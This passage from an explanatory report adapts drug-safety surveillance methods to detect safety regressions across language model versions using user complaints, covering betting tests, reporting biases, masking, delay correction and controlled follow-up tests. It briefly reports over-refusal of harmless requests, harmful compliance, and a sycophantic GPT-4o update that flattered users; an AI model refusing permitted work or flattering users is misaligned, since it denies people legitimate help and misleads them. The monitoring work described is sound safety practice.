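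| All rejected applicants | 2.3 | 519 reports | 1.65 | 9,977 reports | 1.89 |
| Weaker finances | 2.7 | 403 reports | 1.65 | 4,629 reports | 1.76 |

The flagged groups had suffered more harm than the guaranteed minimum, β ÷ b. With β = 1.8, this minimum is 1.29 for the first pattern, but only 0.78 and 0.67 for the other two, which would be compatible with less harm than average. The guarantee allows for the worst case, in which the flagged group is also the most inclined to complain. In this data, the groups that the betting test flagged did usually suffer more harm, but a developer with only the reports could not check this.

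At every β, the first alarm came soonest when complaints were misleading because applicants with weaker finances complained most. The asymptotic Z-test was especially vulnerable to this pattern. With β = 1.6, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the flagged groups had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

A small increase in β could also greatly delay alarms. For the first pattern, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the betting test take about 26 times as many reports, and one of the 100 runs produced no alarm within 40,000 reports. The Z-test valid for any sample size produced no alarm in any run. Alarms take longer because the test looks for a group's share of reports to exceed β times its share of users, and a higher β makes that excess smaller.

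### What is missing for language models

Betting tests have already detected changes in language models' answers. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, removed the safety training from copies of three open models and compared the toxicity of the copies' answers with the originals'. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered copies almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. The researchers chose the prompts and measured every answer, but the data for a test on user reports depend on who uses the model and who complains.

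The closest calculation on real complaints about a language model concerns a topic rather than a group of users. In their r/ChatGPT study, Dai and colleagues linked at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 to emotional use, which they put at 1.8% of ChatGPT use, so it was over-represented by a factor of about 17. They see this as some evidence of how strongly the change affected these users, or how strongly the users felt it did. But people attached to a model may be far more likely to post about losing it, so b could be very large.

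Applying the test to groups of users requires knowing each group's share of users. A developer can usually estimate this for languages, but seldom for ethnicity or disability, and outsiders may not know it for any group. If a group's true share of users is 1.5 times the recorded one, an alarm at β = 2 shows an over-representation of only 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33. Estimating a combined group's share by multiplying separate shares, as in the vaccine study, could cause such an error, for example if speakers of a language were younger than other users.

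A group's share of use may also differ from its share of users. People who talk to a model three times as often as average will have about three times as many chances to encounter a failure. The developer could use shares of conversations instead, which would give the relative risk per conversation.

The test also requires each reporter's group. Vaccine reports record age and sex, but a developer who inferred the group from the text could err in either direction. Suppose teenagers are 5% of users and send 20% of reports, and a classifier recognises 80% of teenagers but mistakes 10% of adults for teenagers. If the developer uses the classifier on both users and reports, teenagers will appear to be 13.5% of users and 24% of reports. Their measured over-representation falls from a factor of 4 to 1.8, so a test with β = 2 will probably never flag them.

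Applying the classifier only to reports, while taking teenagers' 5% share of users from account records, causes the opposite error. Even if teenagers sent just 5% of reports, the classifier would estimate their share at 13.5%. They would appear over-represented by a factor of 2.7, and the test would eventually raise a false alarm.

The users exposed to each version can change from day to day. A new version may reach paying customers first, so a group with many paying customers could send an unusually large share of the early reports even if the version works equally well for everyone. Dai and colleagues say the method can handle user shares that change over time, but the developer would have to record which users had each version on each day. Each release would also need a new test, starting at a wealth of 1. If a version lasted only a few months, a group with 0.1% of users might send fewer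 than the roughly 29 reports needed for an alarm.

An alarm for one version would show only a gap between groups. To show a drop, the developer would also have to compare the group's share of reports across versions or send the same prompts to both versions.

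## What distorts signals from user reports

A rise in reports of a failure can mean that the failure has become more common, that more people are using the model, or that users complain more readily. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that public databases of AI incidents mix these three causes. Most reporting biases change how readily people complain, and they rarely affect every group, failure and version equally.

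### Harmful answers that nobody complains about

Users who are refused have a reason to report it, whether or not their request was harmless, but users who ask for instructions to make a weapon and receive them have no reason to report the answer. User reports therefore overrepresent over-refusal relative to harmful compliance.

Suppose an old version wrongly refuses 10,000 harmless requests and gives 1,000 harmful answers. If users report 1% of the refusals and 0.1% of the harmful answers, the developer receives 101 complaints. A new version refuses half as many harmless requests but gives twice as many harmful answers. Complaints fall to 52, so the new version looks better even though harmful answers have doubled.

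User reports are least likely to reveal a drop in safety behaviour that harms the people a request is about, rather than the user. A user who follows dangerous medical advice may report it later, but if a user asks for a joke that mocks Sikh classmates, the classmates never see the conversation.

The argument that users report harmful compliance less often than over-refusal rests on incentives, and the evidence for it is indirect. In OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, users seemed to like a version that flattered them. This shows that users can approve of answers that are bad for them, but it doesn't show how large the difference in reporting is.

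A developer can check for this bias by reviewing a random sample of conversations, including ones nobody reported. In their proposal for aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues describe Clio, an Anthropic system that groups conversations with Claude and has Claude label the groups. Clio shows how people use the model without relying on user reports, though someone would still have to judge whether the answers were harmful.

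### Under-reporting and unequal reporting

Governments do not require reports of harm from chatbots as they do for medicines. Reiter adds in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that most people don't know about the voluntary databases that collect such reports, so the databases' coverage is very uneven.

When some groups report a smaller fraction of the harms they experience than others do, those groups look safer than they are. For example, a complaint form that exists only in English will discourage speakers of other languages, who may also be the users with the weakest protection. If every group reported the same small fraction of harms, there would be fewer reports, but each group's share of them would still be accurate on average.

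Drug regulators have two ways to rely less on voluntary reports. The US vaccine database that Dai and colleagues used to test for over-representation combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. The US Food and Drug Administration also looks for signals in health-insurance claims through its Sentinel Initiative, which Tan and colleagues describe as an alternative to spontaneous reports.

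Health records can provide a similar check on chatbots. Reiter describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues that searched psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025. They found 38 cases, less than 0.1% of the patients, where chatbot use had caused harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions. Such notes can include people who would never file a report, but only if a clinician noticed the harm and wrote it down.

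A developer can also measure unequal reporting directly. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 harmful answers in each of two languages, of which users reported 20 in the first language and 10 in the second. Speakers of the first language appear twice as likely to report a harmful answer, but even with 2,000 harmful answers reviewed, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.3.

### Publicity and masking

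When a failure makes the news, more users recognise it and some go looking for it. Dai and colleagues found that some posts about ChatGPT's sycophancy came from people who had deliberately provoked an extreme answer, for example by asking for monologues from unsavoury fictional characters. These posts may reveal a real weakness, but they don't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

Publicity can exaggerate a signal, but it can also hide one, which is called *masking*. Masking happens because disproportionality measures compare reports with other reports. The table starts from the earlier example, where 30 of the new version's 1,000 reports concerned one failure, compared with 100 of 10,000 for other versions.

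| Situation | New version: this failure, other failures | Other versions: this failure, other failures | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 30, 970 | 100, 9,900 | 3.06 |
| 400 extra reports of the same failure on other versions | 30, 970 | 500, 9,900 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 extra reports of slow replies on the new version | 30, 2,970 | 100, 9,900 | 1.00 |

In the second row, a news story about an older version has prompted 400 more people to report the failure in that version. The interval for the odds ratio is now 0.42 to 0.89, so the new version looks significantly better than the others, although it has not changed. In the third row, complaints about an unrelated problem so outnumber the 30 reports that the signal disappears.

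The two kinds of masking need different remedies. If the 400 extra reports arrived after the story, the analyst can restrict the comparison to earlier reports. Tan and colleagues note that analysts can calculate expected counts from part of a database, such as a range of years. For the third row, the analyst can exclude reports of slow replies, which restores the ratio to 3.06. Counting reports per million conversations also works for the third row, because slow replies do not change the 30 reports of the original failure, but it does not correct for publicity, which has raised the number of reports about the older versions.

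Publicity within one group can also create a false subgroup signal. In the earlier example, the failure's share of reports rose much more among Portuguese speakers than among others. If a Brazilian newspaper had covered the failure just after the release, the coverage could explain that difference. If the old version is still in use, the analyst can check whether Portuguese speakers' reports of the failure in that version rose in the same weeks.

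### Novelty and delay

People may report more problems with a new version because they experiment more with it and notice how it differs from the old one. Suppose every version receives 9 reports per million conversations in its first month and 3 per million in its sixth. A developer who compared the new version's first month with the old version's sixth would conclude that the new one was three times as bad. The developer could then mistake the later fall to 3 for a successful repair.

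Comparing versions the same number of days after release removes this error if users react to each release in the same way. The reporting odds ratio also removes it if novelty increases every kind of complaint equally. Neither method helps if users are reacting to one conspicuous change, such as GPT-5's cooler tone.

Reporting delays can make the newest version look safer than it is, because reports about it may not have arrived yet. In the data that Abraham and colleagues analysed, the average delay was 170 days for incidents with self-driving vehicles. For deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people), the median delay since 2021 was one day and the average was 17.

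*Nowcasting* corrects for reporting delay by dividing the number of reports received by the share that should have arrived by now. If 20% of reports usually arrive within a month and 12 have arrived, the estimated total is 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60. This also multiplies the typical chance error by five, from about 3.5 reports to about 17. The correction assumes that delays stay the same, but publicity may lead people to report sooner. Delays can also differ by group, for example if staff have to translate some reports before counting them.

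Analysts should date each report by when the conversation happened, not when the report arrived. In one of Abraham and colleagues' models, self-driving incidents became more frequent over time when dated by when they occurred, but less frequent when dated by when they were reported.

### Duplicates and organised campaigns

One failure can produce many reports. The AI Incident Database held 565 reports about the 75 self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied (7.5 per incident) and 1,114 reports about 296 deepfake incidents (3.8 per incident). Counting reports instead of incidents would give the average self-driving incident about twice the weight of the average deepfake incident.

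Duplicate reports can create a signal where there is almost none. If 10 people each sent three of the 30 reports in the original example, counting each person once would lower the odds ratio from 3.06 to 1.02. Anytime-valid tests are vulnerable too, because their guarantee doesn't cover copies of one complaint. In the earlier betting test on a language group with 5% of users, ten copies at the start would raise an alarm.

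Removing reports with similar wording can undercount a real failure, since many people may write almost the same complaint about it. Matching reports by account and conversation is safer, and a form inside the product can record both. For reports from social media, an analyst can calculate the result with and without the suspected duplicates.

An organised campaign is harder to classify because its reports may all be true. If a disability organisation asks its members to report bad answers, the group's share of reports will rise even if the model treats its members no worse than before. Shared phrases, a sudden burst of reports or many visits from the same link can reveal a campaign. The developer should still investigate the failures described, but should not use the size of the burst to estimate how common they are.

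### Reports filed under the wrong version

Random errors about which version produced an answer make versions look more alike. If 10% of the reports about other versions in the original example were misfiled under the new version, its odds ratio would fall from 3.06 to 2.02.

Errors can be systematic. After a story about a dangerous new model, users may blame it for answers that an older one gave. If they wrongly attributed 20 of the older versions' 100 reports of this failure to the new version, its odds ratio would rise to 6.4.

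The automatic snapshot labels suggested earlier would prevent both errors. Without them, the analyst can leave out reports from the days when a provider was switching users between versions, although this discards some of the earliest evidence.

With reliable identifiers, a developer can compare two versions in service at the same time. Dai and colleagues suggest using batches of a medicine as the groups in their test to find a badly made batch, and model versions could serve as groups in the same way. Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version, each version handles half the conversations, and 70 of 100 reports of dangerous advice concern the new one. The new version's reporting rate is then 2.3 times the old version's, with an interval of about 1.5 to 3.6.

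Random assignment makes the two sets of users similar, and general publicity and delay should affect both about equally. Users who know they have the new version may still complain more readily. This design is a proposal, and it cannot reveal harmful answers that nobody wants to report.

### Changes in who uses the model

A new version may attract different users, and different users complain about different things. In this invented example, reports of dangerous advice are more common among people who use the model for companionship:

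| Users | Old version | New version | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 100 of 1,000 reports | 40 of 400 reports | 1.0 |
| All others | 90 of 9,000 reports | 6 of 600 reports | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 190 of 10,000 reports | 46 of 1,000 reports | 2.5 |

The overall ratio of 2.5 (interval 1.8 to 3.5) would count as a signal, but it rose only because companionship users now send 40% of reports instead of 10%. Dangerous advice makes up no larger a share of complaints from either kind of user than before.

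Comparing like with like in this way is called *stratification*. Vaccine monitors do something similar when they compare reports of a symptom with its past rate, which they sometimes calculate separately for each subgroup. Stratification works only for features that someone has recorded. Tan and colleagues list selection bias and confounding (a hidden difference between the groups compared) among the reasons that drug reports cannot establish cause.

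Like the earlier split by language, stratification makes every count smaller. It can also remove a real effect of the release. If the new version's friendlier manner drew people into using it for companionship, the adjusted ratio would hide that more people were using the model in a riskier way.

### What comparing two versions cancels

Some groups always report more readily than others. This makes it hard to interpret over-representation in one version, but a comparison of two versions can remove the problem. As the previous section explained, over-representation equals relative risk multiplied by the group's relative reporting tendency, which is its report-to-incidence ratio divided by the average one. Let O be over-representation, R relative risk and T reporting tendency. For versions 1 and 2:

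O₁ = R₁ × T₁ and O₂ = R₂ × T₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives:

O₂ ÷ O₁ = (R₂ ÷ R₁) × (T₂ ÷ T₁)

If the reporting tendency has not changed, the last term is 1, and the change in over-representation equals the change in relative risk.

Suppose a group has 10% of users and its share of reports rises from 30% under version 1 to 45% under version 2. Its over-representation goes from 3 to 4.5, so its relative risk has risen by half. The developer doesn't need to know how readily the group reports problems, because the relative risk rises by half whether the group reports three times as readily as average (from 1 to 1.5) or as readily as everyone else (from 3 to 4.5).

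A constant error in the group's share of users cancels out too. If the group actually makes up 15% of users instead of 10%, its over-representation rose from 2 to 3, which is still a 50% increase.

The group's absolute risk may nevertheless have fallen. If its relative risk rose from 1 to 1.5 while harm among all users fell from 20 to 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, the group's own rate fell from 20 to 15. A group whose relative risk rises by half is worse off in absolute terms only if overall harm falls by less than a third. Analysts cannot tell from the group's share of reports how much overall harm fell.

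The calculation also depends on the number of reports. With 200 reports about each version, the 95% interval for the rise is a factor of 1.16 to 1.95. With 40 reports about each, it is 0.84 to 2.7, so the group's relative risk might not have risen.

The assumption that the group's reporting tendency is constant fails if publicity or a campaign reaches the group between the two releases. If that tendency rose by half relative to the average, this alone would explain the rise from 30% to 45%. Complaints that the release should not have affected, such as those about billing, provide a check. If the group's share of billing complaints also rose by half, its members have probably become more willing to complain in general.

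Mistaken reports can also change the ratio, even when users' reporting habits stay the same. Suppose 100 of a group's 10,000 users suffer harm and half of them report it, while 1% of the other 9,900 send a mistaken report. That makes 50 + 99 = 149 reports. If the number harmed doubles to 200, there will be 100 + 98 = 198 reports, an increase of only about a third. Reading the transcripts and removing reports that describe no failure reduces this error.

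Another result from Dai and colleagues shows how much mistaken reports matter. Suppose a group is over-represented by at least 1.5. Its harmed members report at twice the average rate for the whole population, and its unharmed members report at exactly that average rate. Then the minimum share of the group that has suffered harm is:

(1.5 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 50%

If unharmed members instead report at 1.5 times the average rate, the minimum falls to zero. An estimate that half of all users have suffered harm may therefore indicate that the group sends more mistaken reports than the analyst assumed.

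Dai and colleagues derived these results for one system at a time. Applying the relative-risk formula to successive versions of a language model is only a proposal.

### A public-health model of AI incidents

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct several reporting biases at once. They adapted methods from disease surveillance to the AI Incident Database, which consists largely of press reports. Their model has three steps:

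1. Correct recent counts for reporting delay.
2. Adjust for exposure, meaning how much people use the technology.
3. Adjust for public attention, using Google search trends.

They then looked for lasting changes in the adjusted series and sorted each period into one of six phases, from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to rare and controlled incidents.

Press reports of self-driving vehicle incidents can be checked against mandatory reports, because companies that test the vehicles in California must report every collision within ten days. The state's figures also include miles driven, a good measure of exposure. From 2019 to 2025, the correlation between monthly press incidents and mandatory collision reports was only 0.123. Allowing two months for press coverage raised it to 0.199, which was still not significant. When Abraham and colleagues assigned phases to each series separately,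 the phases matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance (kappa of 0.062).

Press coverage can rise even when collisions fall. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records dropped to almost none, from six to eight a month. In the press database, the average level of incidents rose over the next six months, though not significantly. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to media coverage of the suspension.

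Some of this disagreement would remain even if journalists covered every event, because the press database also includes incidents outside California and some that were not collisions, such as a navigation app's directions during a wildfire.

The number of incidents reported in the press stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles fell, so growing use could explain why the count did not fall. But neither trend was significant, and the incidents came from several places while the miles came only from California.

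For deepfakes, nobody records total use. Abraham and colleagues used stars, a kind of bookmark, on eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gave older stars less weight. They fitted this model, where t is time:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × search interest + log(exposure)

When search interest was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of incidents was 1.88 times as high. This result was not significant (p = 0.121), and its standard error implies an interval from about 0.85 to 4.2. The data are compatible with a large effect of public attention or none. Adjusting for attention can also remove part of a real increase in harm, because such an increase would make more people search for the subject.

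In the model, a lasting rise in deepfake risk began in March 2022, about a year before raw counts surged. The rise also appeared under other settings, but with different dates. Incidents peaked at 13.2 a month between February and September 2025, yet in a more detailed version of the analysis the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the measure of exposure had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the measure had grown faster than the incidents.

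They also acknowledge that early incidents attracted less coverage, so the baseline may be too low, and that the counts give a minor demonstration the same weight as a multimillion-dollar fraud. They conclude that such a model cannot determine risk by itself and should inform a panel of experts.

The study did not cover refusals or language model versions. A developer monitoring its own model has better data in one respect, because it can count conversations instead of relying on stars. It can also adapt the delay correction. Search trends are less useful for a subgroup, because they would seldom show which users had heard about a failure.

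### From a signal to a controlled test

Even after these corrections, a signal still needs a controlled test. This route is a proposal that combines the checks above with the earlier tests for a drop:

1. **Remove duplicates.** Keep one report per conversation, and mark possible campaigns.
2. **Identify the version.** Find the snapshot, system prompt, filters and account type behind each answer. Set aside reports where the version is uncertain.
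3. **Describe the failure.** Read the transcripts and write down what the user asked, in which language, and what was wrong with the answer.
4. **Write matched prompts.** For each new request that fits the description, write a counterpart that changes only the suspected feature, such as the language or the group named. Add harmless requests to measure over-refusal.
5. **Run both versions.** Use the same settings, and have someone who doesn't know which version wrote each response check a sample of the labels.
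6. **Test for a drop and a relative drop.** Compare the versions prompt by prompt, and resample each request together with its counterpart.

The reported prompts are a poor basis for measuring the drop because users chose them after seeing the new version fail. Suppose each version fails on its own random 20% of requests and always gives the same answer to the same request. The new version will fail on every reported prompt and the old one on about 20%, which creates a false drop of 80 percentage points. The estimate should therefore come from new prompts, as with a subgroup found by a search. The reported prompts are still useful for checking that the developer has reproduced the failure.

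If the new version fails more often than the old one on the matched prompts, the developer has found a drop. If both fail equally often, the problem is an older one that users have only now noticed, and it may still need fixing. If neither fails, the test may have left out something that mattered. For example, the April 2025 update changed how ChatGPT used memory, so a test with single messages and no stored memories could miss a failure that depends on those memories. The developer should then replay whole conversations, with the users' permission, before dismissing the reports.

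All of this requires the old version to be available. Reports can arrive months after the conversations they describe, so a developer should keep each retired snapshot runnable long after its replacement launches.
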